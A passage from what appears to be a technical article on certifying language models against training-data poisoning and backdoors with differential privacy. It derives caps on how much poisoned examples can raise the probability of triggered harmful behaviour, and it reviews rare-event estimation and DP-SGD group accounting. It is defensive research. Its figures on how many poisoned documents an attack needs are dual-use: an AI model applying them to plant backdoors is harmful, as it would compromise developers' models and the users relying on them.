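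The attacker has to choose the prompt without knowing the training noise. Backdoor attacks usually meet this condition because the trigger is already in the poisoned documents. If the attacker searches the finished model for a string that works, the search becomes part of the process that the bound describes, and p₀ is the probability that the same search would succeed against a clean model. For a thorough search, p₀ could be close to 1, which would make the bound uninformative.

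### The clean dataset may not exist

To calculate the cap, a developer needs p₀, which depends on training with the clean data. But if someone has poisoned the training data, the developer may have only the poisoned version. The clean dataset is then the data the developer would have collected if the attacker had done nothing.

The inequality still holds because it applies to every pair of datasets that differ in at most k examples, whether or not anyone has a copy of both. A developer can also use it to bound the probability under clean data from the probability under poisoned data. Suppose the developer trains several private models on the available data and finds that they comply with a triggered request 0.1% of the time on average. If kε = 2 and at most k examples are poisoned, training without the poison would have given a probability between about 0.014% and 0.74%.

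This calculation adds little when the developer knows the trigger, since the developer can test the model on it directly. The bound is most useful for triggers nobody has guessed. For those, the developer has to argue that a clean model would almost never misbehave, and such a small probability is itself difficult to estimate.

"Clean" also means only that this attacker's changes are absent. The dataset may still contain harmful material from other people, or poison from another attacker that the developer did not include in k. If clean models already comply with a harmful request 30% of the time and kε = 0.5, poisoning can raise this to at most 49%. The limit on the change is fairly tight, but the clean models are already unsafe.

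Private training can also affect the starting probability. The clean run in the comparison must use the same noise as the poisoned run, and this noise may make a model less reliable at refusing. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* describes a similar problem in classifiers that many users train together. A smaller ε always tightened the guaranteed limit on the attacker's success. But the number of malicious users who provably could not change the predictions was highest at an intermediate ε, about 0.63 for handwritten digits and 0.15 for small photographs. With more noise, the classifiers were less certain of the correct label, so a smaller change could alter the prediction.

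Certificates that do not use differential privacy also work without a clean dataset. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote on the next token. They assume that one changed example can completely control one model's vote. If 60 models vote for the winning token and 35 for the runner-up, changing 12 examples cannot alter the result. Removing a poisoned example counts as a change, so if the data contains at most 12 of them, training without them would have led to the same token. As with differential privacy, the guarantee covers only the effect of poisoning, so clean training could still have led to a bad token.

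### Does an average over runs protect the one deployed model?

A developer could object that users will talk to only one model, which either has a backdoor or does not. A statement about thousands of training runs that never take place may seem irrelevant to whether this model is safe.

The attacker has to choose documents without knowing the noise that the training run will draw. Similarly, a thief's first guess at a random four-digit PIN has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, even though the bank has already fixed the PIN. If qₖ is at most 0.22%, the attacker has at most a 0.22% chance of getting a model that misbehaves half of the time. This is the relevant risk for a developer deciding whether to train on unverified data.

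The 0.22% no longer applies once there is evidence about the finished model. If a tester finds a strange word that makes the model comply, the developer should investigate that model, even if such models were expected to be rare. Choosing among several runs also weakens the guarantee. A developer who trains 20 models and releases the one with the best test scores might pick a backdoored one. The chance that at least one of the 20 is backdoored can be as high as 4.4%.

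Repeated training has the same effect. If the poisoned pages stay online and a developer retrains every week for a year, the chance of at least one backdoored model can reach about 11%. Many developers also collect the same web pages. If 1,000 of them train differentially private models with these parameters, an average of up to about two models could be backdoored, and the attacker would only need to find out which ones.

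The objection is also right that a single model's failures occur together. With a cap of 0.11%, a million triggered requests produce at most about 1,100 compliant answers on average. That average could come from every possible model complying about 1,100 times, or from a 0.11% chance of getting a model that complies all million times. The second case may be much worse for a developer who could cope with occasional harmful answers but not with a model that always gives them. Such a developer should look at the limit on qₖ as well as the cap.

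Using many models can bring the deployed system closer to the average. For their certificates, Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 classifiers on handwritten digits and 1,000 on small photographs, and the federated-learning study averaged up to 1,000 privately trained models. A chatbot developer could train 1,000 models with independent noise and randomly assign each conversation to one model. The expected number of backdoored models would be at most about two, so a backdoor would be unlikely to affect most conversations. Since each conversation uses only one model, the factor for its text would still be exp(kε).

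However, training 1,000 large language models would be far too expensive for most developers. It would also weaken the privacy of the people in the data, because the ε values of the separate runs add up to 1,000ε under the basic composition rule.

A certificate can also be deterministic, meaning that it does not depend on chance. *Run-Off Election* (2023), a study of voting defences for classifiers, distinguishes such certificates from stochastic ones. Ghitu and Wicker's voting method gives a deterministic certificate. Its guarantee holds for the models that the developer has actually trained, with no exception for unlucky runs, but it covers a token only when the vote is decisive enough. The bound from differential privacy applies to every prompt and every text, although it may be too loose to rule anything out.

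## Behaviours that a clean model almost never shows

Attackers usually want to plant behaviours that a clean model almost never shows. How well the bound constrains these behaviours depends on which kind of differential privacy the training satisfies. Because the bound limits how many times more probable a behaviour can become, it might seem to leave the rarest ones almost unconstrained. If a clean model shows a behaviour once in a billion answers, for example, its probability could grow a millionfold and still be only 0.1%.

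### Pure privacy: large ratios, small probabilities

Under pure differential privacy the factor exp(kε) is the same for every behaviour, so the cap on a behaviour's probability is proportional to its starting probability p₀. In the earlier example with ε = 0.1 and 70 poisoned documents, a behaviour that starts at one in a million can reach about one in 900, while one that starts at one in a billion can reach only about one in 900,000. The objection is right that a thousandfold rise is large, but a developer mostly cares how often the behaviour occurs.

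Whether one in 900,000 is low enough depends on how many queries the model receives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. At that rate, an attacker who knows the trigger and sends a million requests would also expect about one success.

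The objection is correct when kε is large. The number of examples an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/p₀, so a modest increase in k can offset a large drop in p₀. At kε = 25 the factor is 72 billion. Even for a behaviour that starts at one in a billion, the bound then exceeds 1 and rules nothing out.

### What δ adds for the rarest behaviours

Approximate privacy changes this because δ does not depend on the behaviour. The derivation follows the same chain of datasets as before. The first changed example gives

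p₁ ≤ exp(ε) · p₀ + δ,

and the next one multiplies all of this by exp(ε) and adds another δ:

p₂ ≤ exp(2ε) · p₀ + exp(ε) · δ + δ.

After k changes, the δ terms form a geometric series, δ · (1 + exp(ε) + … + exp((k−1)ε)). Summing it gives

pₖ ≤ exp(kε) · p₀ + δ · (exp(kε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1).

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* defines group privacy with the same formula. The formula's second term does not contain p₀. With ε = 0.1, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ and 100 poisoned examples, that term is 0.023%, and the caps are as follows.

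| Starting probability p₀ | First term | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0022% | 0.025% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000022% | 0.023% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.023% |

Making the behaviour rarer than one in a billion hardly lowers the cap, and even an impossible behaviour has a cap of 0.023%. The formula gives almost the same result as pure privacy would if the behaviour had started at

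p₀ + δ / (exp(ε) − 1).

The added amount is about 10δ at ε = 0.1 and 0.6δ at ε = 1. If a behaviour starts well below that amount, making it rarer still does not lower its limit. The 0.023% limit still constrains such behaviours, but it is the same for all of them. With VaultGemma's δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ and ε of 2, the bound rules nothing out from 13 poisoned examples onwards, however rare the behaviour.

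In a simple case, training would use up its δ by failing outright. Suppose a bug switches the noise off in one run out of a billion. An attacker could then plant anything in that run, including a behaviour that normal training would never produce. The bug would add only one δ to the attacker's chances, however many examples the attacker controlled. The formula must also cover worse procedures, in which every changed example contributes a new δ and later examples multiply it.

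Ma and colleagues proved the corresponding result for attack costs in their Theorem 4. It needs an extra assumption, that the size of the cost C never exceeds some number C̄, because an event with probability δ could otherwise carry an unlimited cost. For costs that are never positive, the theorem says

J(D̃) ≥ exp(kε) · (J(D) − b) + b, where b = C̄δ / (exp(ε) − 1),

and the cost also cannot fall below −C̄. Setting C to minus the probability of the behaviour makes C̄ = 1 and turns this into the cap for text.

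They also remark that when δ is above zero, an attacker might reduce a non-negative cost to zero, which is impossible under pure privacy. If the cost is the probability that the model refuses a triggered request, zero cost means it never refuses. For a model that almost always refuses after clean training, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, the theorem rules this out only below 184 poisoned examples.

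### Gaussian differential privacy

A single pair of ε and δ is a crude description of training with Gaussian noise, because the same training run satisfies differential privacy for many pairs, with a smaller δ for every larger ε. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proposed a definition with a single parameter, μ (mu), that covers all the pairs.

Gaussian differential privacy is based on a standard problem in statistics. Someone sees one number and has to decide whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. When μ is small, the curves overlap almost completely and the decision is little better than a guess. A training procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if it is at least as hard to tell from the trained model which of two neighbouring datasets the developer used as it is to tell which curve the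 number came from.

A rule for deciding can raise a false alarm, by choosing the second curve when the number came from the first, or it can miss the second curve. If the false-alarm rate is α, the lowest possible miss rate is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share back into z. Dong and colleagues call this relation between the two error rates a trade-off function.

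It becomes a limit on poisoning if the rule is to sample one answer from the model and call the data poisoned when the answer shows the behaviour. The false-alarm rate of this rule is p₀ and its miss rate is 1 − p₁. Substituting these and rearranging gives

Φ⁻¹(p₁) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ.

Every probability thus has a position on the bell curve, and one changed example can move it to the right by at most μ. A probability of 50% is at 0, 0.1% is at −3.09 and one in a million is at −4.75. Since k examples can move the position by at most kμ, the cap is

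pₖ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ).

Dong and colleagues prove the general form of this group rule and show that it cannot be improved in general. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses trade-off functions in the same way to bound how far an attacker can lower the probability of a classifier's most likely label.

| Starting probability p₀ | Cap at kμ = 1 | Cap at kμ = 3 | Cap at kμ = 5 | kμ needed to reach 50% |
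|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 46% | 97% | 3.1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0087% | 4.0% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000029% | 0.14% | 16% | 6.0 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000008% | 0.0027% | 2.1% | 7.0 |

At kμ = 1, a behaviour that starts at one in 1,000 can become up to 18 times more probable, and one that starts at one in a trillion can become up to 800 times more probable. The permitted ratio therefore grows as behaviours get rarer, as the objection suggests. The cap on the probability itself still falls in every column, and unlike the cap with δ, it keeps falling towards zero.

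Rarity gives only limited protection, though. An attacker needs only about 2.3 times as many examples to raise the one-in-a-trillion behaviour to 50% as to raise the one-in-1,000 behaviour to 50%, although the former is a billion times rarer. Under pure privacy with ε = 0.1, the ratio is about 4.3. The first ratio is smaller because the bell curve's tails thin so quickly that a small further step from the centre corresponds to a much smaller probability. The necessary kμ therefore grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of 1/p₀.

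Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline, and μ = 6 almost no guarantee at all. At μ = 0.5, an attacker would need at least 7 poisoned examples for the behaviour that starts with a probability of one in 1,000, and at least 15 for the one that starts at one in a trillion.

### The same training run under two guarantees

Dong and colleagues also give the exact conversion between the two kinds of guarantee. Training satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if and only if it satisfies approximate privacy for every ε ≥ 0 with

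δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − exp(ε) · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, this gives δ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, the value in the earlier example. The last two columns below therefore describe the same training run. The first column describes a hypothetical run with the same ε but δ = 0. Each column gives the smallest number of poisoned examples that could raise the probability of the behaviour to 50%.

| Starting probability p₀ | Pure, ε = 0.1 | Approximate, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | Gaussian, μ = 0.02 |
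|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 | 63 | 155 |
| 1 in a million | 132 | 132 | 238 |
| 1 in a billion | 201 | 176 | 300 |
| 1 in a trillion | 270 | 177 | 352 |

The approximate column stops growing at 177, while the Gaussian column keeps growing. The plateau comes from summarizing the run with one (ε, δ) pair. Using ε = 0.14 instead, where δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, raises the last entry from 177 to 193 but lowers the first from 63 to 45.

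The Gaussian column is higher even than the pure one because the factor per example shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common. With μ = 0.02, one example can multiply a probability of one in a trillion by 1.15, but a probability of one in 1,000 by only 1.07. Pure privacy with ε = 0.1 allows a factor of 1.105 for every example.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found that Gaussian differential privacy describes practical DP-SGD runs with almost no error. One run trained an image classifier for 2,000 steps, with each example in about a third of the batches. A precise analysis of that run showed that, at a false positive rate of 10%, an attack that tries to infer whether a record was in the training data detects at most 61% of the records that were there. The limit calculated from the run's ε at δ =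 10⁻⁵ is 99.95%.

If a behaviour starts at 10%, these percentages also cap how often it can appear after one example is poisoned. Even with the better description, the bound for this run is weak. The 61% corresponds to a μ of about 1.56, so five poisoned examples are enough for the bound to allow a one-in-a-trillion behaviour half of the time.

The Gaussian approximation also needs the most care for very rare behaviours. Dong and colleagues prove that a combination of many small private steps approaches Gaussian differential privacy, but the match is only approximate for a finite number of steps. Gomez and colleagues warn that values of μ calculated this way are optimistic, which is dangerous for a defender because the cap comes out too low.

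Random batches can make the approximation fail. In one step of DP-SGD with noise level σ = 1, a poisoned example might have a 1% chance of entering the batch. Adding the example to the training data can then move an outcome with a probability of 0.1% by about 0.05 on the bell curve, and an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion by about 0.31. The shift is larger for the rarer outcome because the few cases in which the example enters the batch account for most of its probability. Thousands of steps even out much of this difference, but the far tail is the last place where the approximation becomes accurate.

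Gomez and colleagues instead calculate the smallest μ whose curve never rises above the run's numerically computed trade-off curve at any false-alarm rate. A developer who wants a cap for a one-in-a-trillion behaviour needs a μ that is valid at that rate, which may be larger than one that fits the middle of the curve.

### One exact text or a whole category

The size of p₀ depends on what counts as the behaviour. The probability of an exact text shrinks quickly with length, because the token probabilities multiply. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 50%, the text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Even a model that always complies with harmful requests can give a particular answer a probability this low, because it could word the answer in many other ways. A tiny cap on the probability of one exact harmful answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

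In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how readily models explain how to make dangerous substances. For most experiments they used the probability of one fixed sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. This measure misses the same instructions in a different word order, which are just as useful to a criminal. They therefore also sampled full answers from one model and counted those that contained a substance-specific keyword. That measure is closer to the real risk but takes much more computation.

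Backdoors usually target a category too. The attacker who plants "BadMagic" wants useful answers to requests that nobody has written yet, so the relevant p₀ is the total probability of all compliant answers, which can be far larger than the probability of any one of them. With μ = 0.02, an attacker would need at least 574 examples to make a text that starts at 10⁻³⁰ appear half of the time, and at least 186 to do the same for a category that starts at 10⁻⁴.

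The definition of approximate differential privacy also applies to the whole category of compliant answers, so a limit on their total probability includes the δ term only once. Adding up separate limits for a billion compliant answers would include it a billion times.

Some attackers want the model to produce particular words. If the aim is to make a coding assistant recommend a malicious web address, the behaviour is the set of all answers that contain the address. A clean model would almost never produce a long random address, so p₀ may be far below one in a trillion, which lowers the pure and Gaussian caps. p₀ is much larger when the target is a fixed classification label, since a clean model may already choose the wrong label several percent of the time.

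Angell and colleagues measured how often ordinary models comply with harmful requests. They gave 313 such requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models trained to refuse them. In one test they always chose the most probable token, and in another they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when always choosing the most probable token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
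|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with a harm probability below five in a million would have less than a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so most of these requests are probably above that level for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who assumed a p₀ of one in a billion for compliance would underestimate it by a factor of thousands. These models are small, and a better-defended model could have much lower rates.

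The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts, but 19% of the time for the most effective rephrasing. An attacker who used that rephrasing would hardly need a backdoor. Since the attacker writes the prompt as well as the trigger, the relevant cap is the one for the wording with the highest p₀.

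### How a developer could know the starting probability

The cap is only as accurate as the estimate of p₀ used to calculate it. The obvious way to estimate p₀ is to sample answers from a clean model and count the harmful ones. If n independent answers include no harmful ones, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the model's harm probability is below about 3/n, because a model with a harm probability of 3/n would produce n harmless answers in a row only about 5% of the time. Ten thousand harmless answers support a limit of 0.03%, while a limit of one in a billion would require three billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

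Researchers have developed methods that need less computation, most of them based on importance sampling. The tester samples answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is a million times less probable under the original model, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is one in two million.

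Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations to push it away from refusal. With 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their direct counts used 10,000 samples, so they could not check the much smaller estimates, some as low as 10⁻¹².

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of even rarer events by retraining the model's weights to make those events more common. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For simple events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the extra training. In the smaller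 model, 95% of repeated estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value.

An error of that size is tolerable because the number of examples an attack needs depends only weakly on p₀. If the true probability is 16 times higher than an estimate of one in a billion, the minimum attack at μ = 0.02 falls from 300 examples to 277. Missing a category of misbehaviour would be more serious. Yang and colleagues warn that estimates can collapse when the altered model favours a few kinds of harmful answer and almost never produces others that are common in the original model.

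For a cap on poisoning, overestimating the probability of a rare behaviour is safer than underestimating it, because an overestimate can only make the developer too cautious. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on events with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ in very small models. The methods that searched for triggering inputs often returned exactly zero for the rarest events, while another method consistently overestimated.

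Unlike Angell and Yang, Parulekar and Liu fix the desired output and estimate how often a randomly drawn input produces it, as Wu and Hilton did before them. This is closer to the case of an unknown trigger, although an attacker's trigger need not resemble a random input. Jones and colleagues address the choice of prompt by extrapolation. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each of several hundred prompts, fit a line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to estimate the highest probability among many more prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten.

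All of these methods examine one trained model, but p₀ is an average over the models that clean training could produce. Suppose one clean run in 1,000 produces a model that always complies with the triggered request. Then p₀ is at least 0.1%, yet a developer who tests a single model will almost certainly find nothing, even with a billion samples. The only direct remedy is to train more clean models. If 20 clean models trained with independent noise all refuse reliably, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 14% of clean runs would misbehave.

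With μ = 0.02, the minimum attack is 55 examples if p₀ is 14% and 300 if p₀ is one in a billion. To justify the larger number, the developer has to assume that other clean runs would behave much like the one tested. A developer who wants to be more cautious about that assumption can set p₀ to one in a million, which lowers the minimum only to 238.

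## Tighter calculations for groups of poisoned examples

The limits so far extend a guarantee for one changed example to k examples. This method works for any private training procedure, but it doesn't account for DP-SGD's random sampling. Each poisoned example has only a small chance of entering a given batch, so most steps use none of the attacker's examples and very few use several at once. A calculation that includes this sampling can give a tighter limit for the same training run.

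### What a single (ε, δ) pair leaves out

Developers usually publish a single (ε, δ) pair, which covers one changed example. Vadhan's standard conversion turns it into (kε, k · exp(kε) · δ) for k examples, where the second term is slightly looser than the sum of δ terms derived earlier. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, explains why this conversion gives a looser bound than necessary. It has to hold for every procedure that satisfies the pair, including ones much worse than DP-SGD, and it ignores all the other pairs that the same run satisfies.

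The conversion also causes numerical errors. Because it multiplies δ by k · exp(kε), the software has to start from a far smaller δ for one example. For a group of nine with kε = 30 and a final δ of one in a million, the starting δ would be about 10⁻²⁰. Ganesh tried a run of 2,000 steps in which each example had a 1% chance of entering each batch and the noise level σ was 1. Google's TensorFlow Privacy library reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, which provides no bound, although a direct calculation for the same run gives a finite ε.

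### How often poisoned examples share a batch

Suppose the attacker adds k examples, and each enters a batch with probability q, independently of the others. The number of poisoned examples in the batch then follows a binomial distribution:

Pr[j poisoned examples in the batch] = (k choose j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ.

Clipping limits each example's gradient to length C, so j poisoned examples can shift the sum of gradients by at most jC. They achieve this only if all their gradients have full length and point the same way. Measured in units of C along that direction, the noisy sum follows a bell curve N(0, σ²) without the poison, centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. With the poison, it follows a mixture of bell curves:

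the sum over j from 0 to k of Pr[j poisoned examples] · N(j, σ²).

With three poisoned examples and q = 1%, the batch contains none of them 97.03% of the time, one 2.94% of the time and two 0.03% of the time. It contains all three about once in a million steps. If σ = 1, the mixture at a point three standard deviations from 0 is 1.34 times as high as the curve without poison. That ratio would be 90 if every batch contained all three examples.

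Ganesh proved that T steps of DP-SGD reveal no more about the k examples than T independent draws from this pair of distributions. Software calculates the distribution of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, then adds up T independent copies. This gives the group's δ for each value of ε. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) introduced the mixture technique and suggested using it for groups.

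In Ganesh's experiments, with δ fixed at one in a million, the old conversion made ε grow exponentially with the group size k. The direct calculation kept the growth close to linear, even where ε was around 50. The bound on poisoning is still weak at such values, because it contains the factor exp(ε), which is about 5 × 10²¹ at ε = 50. A developer benefits most from the direct calculation by keeping the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs and choosing the one that gives the lowest cap on the behaviour of concern.

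The mixture cannot be improved without further assumptions about the model or the data. Ganesh gives a simple case that reaches it, in which every poisoned example always has the same full-length gradient and the other examples have zero gradient. The proof assumes that an observer sees the model after every step, but chatbot users see only the final one. Ganesh conjectures that hiding the intermediate models makes little or no difference for neural networks in general.

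Many developers use batches of a fixed size instead of sampling each example independently. A poisoned example then replaces a clean one, and the sum of gradients can shift by up to 2C, because adding the poisoned gradient and removing the clean one can each shift it by up to C. In Ganesh's set-up, fixed-size batches needed about twice as much noise for nearly the same guarantee. A developer who trains with fixed-size batches but calculates the cap for independent sampling would get a cap that is too low.

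### A quick estimate for a whole run

A simple approximation shows how the training settings affect the limit. According to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, a step of DP-SGD with a large σ/q behaves almost like one that always includes the example but has noise σ/q. The shift from k examples is then k · q/σ standard deviations per step. Shifts from separate steps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives

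kμ ≈ k · q · √T / σ.

As before, μ is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. The product k · q is the average number of poisoned examples in a batch, so the estimate replaces the mixture with its average shift.

The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, used σ = 3 and batches of 128. Eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps, so μ is about 0.048 per example. The table compares three ways to calculate the smallest attack that could raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 50% in this run.

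| Calculation | Minimum number of poisoned examples |
|---|---|
| One pair (ε = 0.152, δ = 10⁻⁵), extended to k examples | 60 |
| Gaussian estimate from the average shift | 100 |
| Gaussian estimate that includes batches with several poisoned examples | about 95 |

Choosing a different δ for the single pair raises the first number only to the low sixties. The average shift is slightly too low because it ignores the extra effect of poisoned examples that fall in the same batch.

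Longer training weakens the guarantee, since poisoned examples can affect the model at each additional step. Training for 15 passes instead of eight increases μ by a factor of 1.37 and lowers the estimate from 100 to 73. Doubling the noise would double the estimate, as would halving q with the same number of steps.

### Certifying individual predictions with Rényi accounting

The first certificates to use group calculations specific to DP-SGD were for image classifiers. Ma and colleagues had bounded the attacker's expected success, whereas *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) certified individual predictions. Its certificate for an image gives a number r such that adding or removing up to r training examples cannot change the label that private training most often produces.

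They used Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average over outcomes instead of the ratio for every outcome. For two distributions with densities p and q, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln ∫ q · (p/q)^α,

where q is a density, not the sampling probability. A larger α gives more weight to outcomes where the ratio p/q is large. If training on neighbouring datasets always keeps this divergence below ε, one changed example can raise a probability p₀ to at most

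(exp(ε) · p₀)^((α−1)/α).

For α = 11, ε = 1 and a starting probability of one in a million, the Rényi limit is 8.7 in a million. Pure privacy with the same ε would give a limit of 2.7 in a million. The Rényi limit has no δ, so, like the Gaussian cap, it keeps falling towards zero as a behaviour gets rarer.

Liu and colleagues certify an image by training many private models with independent noise and counting how many choose each label. They use the counts to calculate a lower limit for the probability of the leading label and an upper limit for the runner-up, at 99.9% confidence. They then search for the largest r at which the leading label must stay ahead.

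They trained 1,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 models on subsets of 10,000 images. On Fashion-MNIST, they reported that 52.21% of test images had a correct label that 80 changes could not alter, compared with at most 27.23% for earlier methods. The next table gives the number of changes they certified per test image.

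| Dataset and network | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 127 | 147 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 89 | 147 |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 | 13 |

With approximate differential privacy instead of Rényi accounting, the median for MNIST fell to 35. Certificates for photographs were much weaker than those for digits, because noisy training lowers the models' confidence in the correct label on harder images.

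Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the models' probabilities for each label instead of counting votes. On MNIST, this raised the largest certificate from 147 to 193 but lowered the median from 127 to 94. Averaging is closer to the case of generated text, where p₀ is also an average of probabilities over training runs.

### The growing shift that the 2023 analysis missed

All the Rényi numbers above come from a mistaken group calculation. For r poisoned examples, Liu and colleagues correctly raised the chance that a batch contains at least one of them from q to 1 − (1 − q)ʳ. But their proof assumed that the r examples together could shift the sum of gradients by at most one clipping length. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately, so r poisoned examples in the same batch can shift the sum by up to r clipping lengths.

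*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* identified the error in 2026 and derived a corrected Rényi bound. The corrected bound keeps the probability 1 − (1 − q)ʳ but replaces the noise σ with σ/r, which has the same effect as assuming that all r poisoned examples enter the batch whenever any of them does. For three poisoned examples and q = 1%, the three versions assign these probabilities to each shift.

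| Shift in clipping lengths | Exact mixture | Liu and colleagues | Corrected Rényi bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.03% | 97.03% | 97.03% |
| 1 | 2.94% | 2.97% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0 | 2.97% |

The 2023 formula is too optimistic. The corrected bound is safe but very pessimistic, and the difference between the two grows with the size of the attack. In the MNIST experiments, if the attacker adds 100 poisoned images, a batch of 128 out of 60,000 images contains 0.213 of them on average, so the average shift can be up to 0.213 clipping lengths. The 2023 formula gives a limit of 0.192, which is too low, and the corrected bound gives 19.2.

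With σ = 3, the average shift determines most of the result, so the error probably inflated the MNIST certificates only moderately. The error could matter much more for ResNet-18, because the comparison with other methods used σ = 0.2. At that noise level, one poisoned example can shift the sum by five standard deviations, and two can shift it by ten. Neither set of published certificates is reliable, because the proof does not cover the attacks they are meant to rule out.

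The corrected Rényi bound is of little use for large groups. For 100 poisoned MNIST images, it allows a 19% chance of a 33-standard-deviation shift at every step, so after thousands of steps it rules out almost nothing. The exact mixture is valid and much tighter, and the 2026 paper uses it for its certificates.

### Privacy profiles and exact numbers of additions and removals

A privacy profile is a function δ(ε) that gives, for every ε, the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds. It contains the same information as the trade-off functions of Dong and colleagues but is easier to calculate when training combines different kinds of randomness. For a group, the profile describes datasets that differ in k examples, so a developer applies it once, rather than k times, to account for the whole attack.

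The 2026 paper calculates a separate profile for every combination of r₊ additions and r₋ removals that makes up the attack. It takes the mixtures for these combinations from *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024), which found that group guarantees designed for a particular training procedure could be much better than generic ones, even over many steps. In each step, the two distributions to compare are

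clean data: the sum over i of Pr[i of the r₋ removed examples in the batch] · N(i, σ²),

poisoned data: the sum over j of Pr[j of the r₊ added examples in the batch] · N(−j, σ²).

Suppose q = 1% and an attacker edits one web page, which counts as one removal and one addition. The original page shifts the sum by +1 in 1% of steps in the clean run, and the new version shifts it by −1 in 1% of steps in the poisoned run. The signs differ to cover the worst case, in which the new page pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction.

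Using a separate profile for each combination of additions and removals avoids loosening the cap unnecessarily. One combination may allow the largest change to common outcomes while another allows the largest change to rare ones. A single profile for all attacks of size k has to cover both, as if one attack could do both at once. With separate profiles, the developer can find the cap for each combination and take the highest. If the attacker can only post new pages, the developer needs only the profile for k additions and no removals.

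### When the leading label is safe

Let p₁ be a lower limit for the probability of the leading label under clean training and p₂ an upper limit for the runner-up. Theorem 4.1 of the 2026 paper certifies the prediction if every combination of additions and removals satisfies

max over ε of exp(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of exp(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

Both terms come from rearranging the definition of approximate differential privacy. If p₁ ≤ exp(ε) · p₁′ + δ(ε), the poisoned probability p₁′ is at least exp(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)). This holds for every ε, so the developer can choose the ε that gives the highest lower bound. The second term applies the same argument to the event that the model does not choose the runner-up. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the leading label's lowest possible probability is above the runner-up's highest possible probability.

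Suppose the labels start with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the profile is Gaussian with kμ = 1. Each term is then 0.74, so the sum is 1.48 and the prediction is safe. At kμ = 1.7, each term is 0.48, so the sum is 0.96 and the certificate fails. With the CIFAR-10 settings above, the certificate holds for up to about 34 changes.

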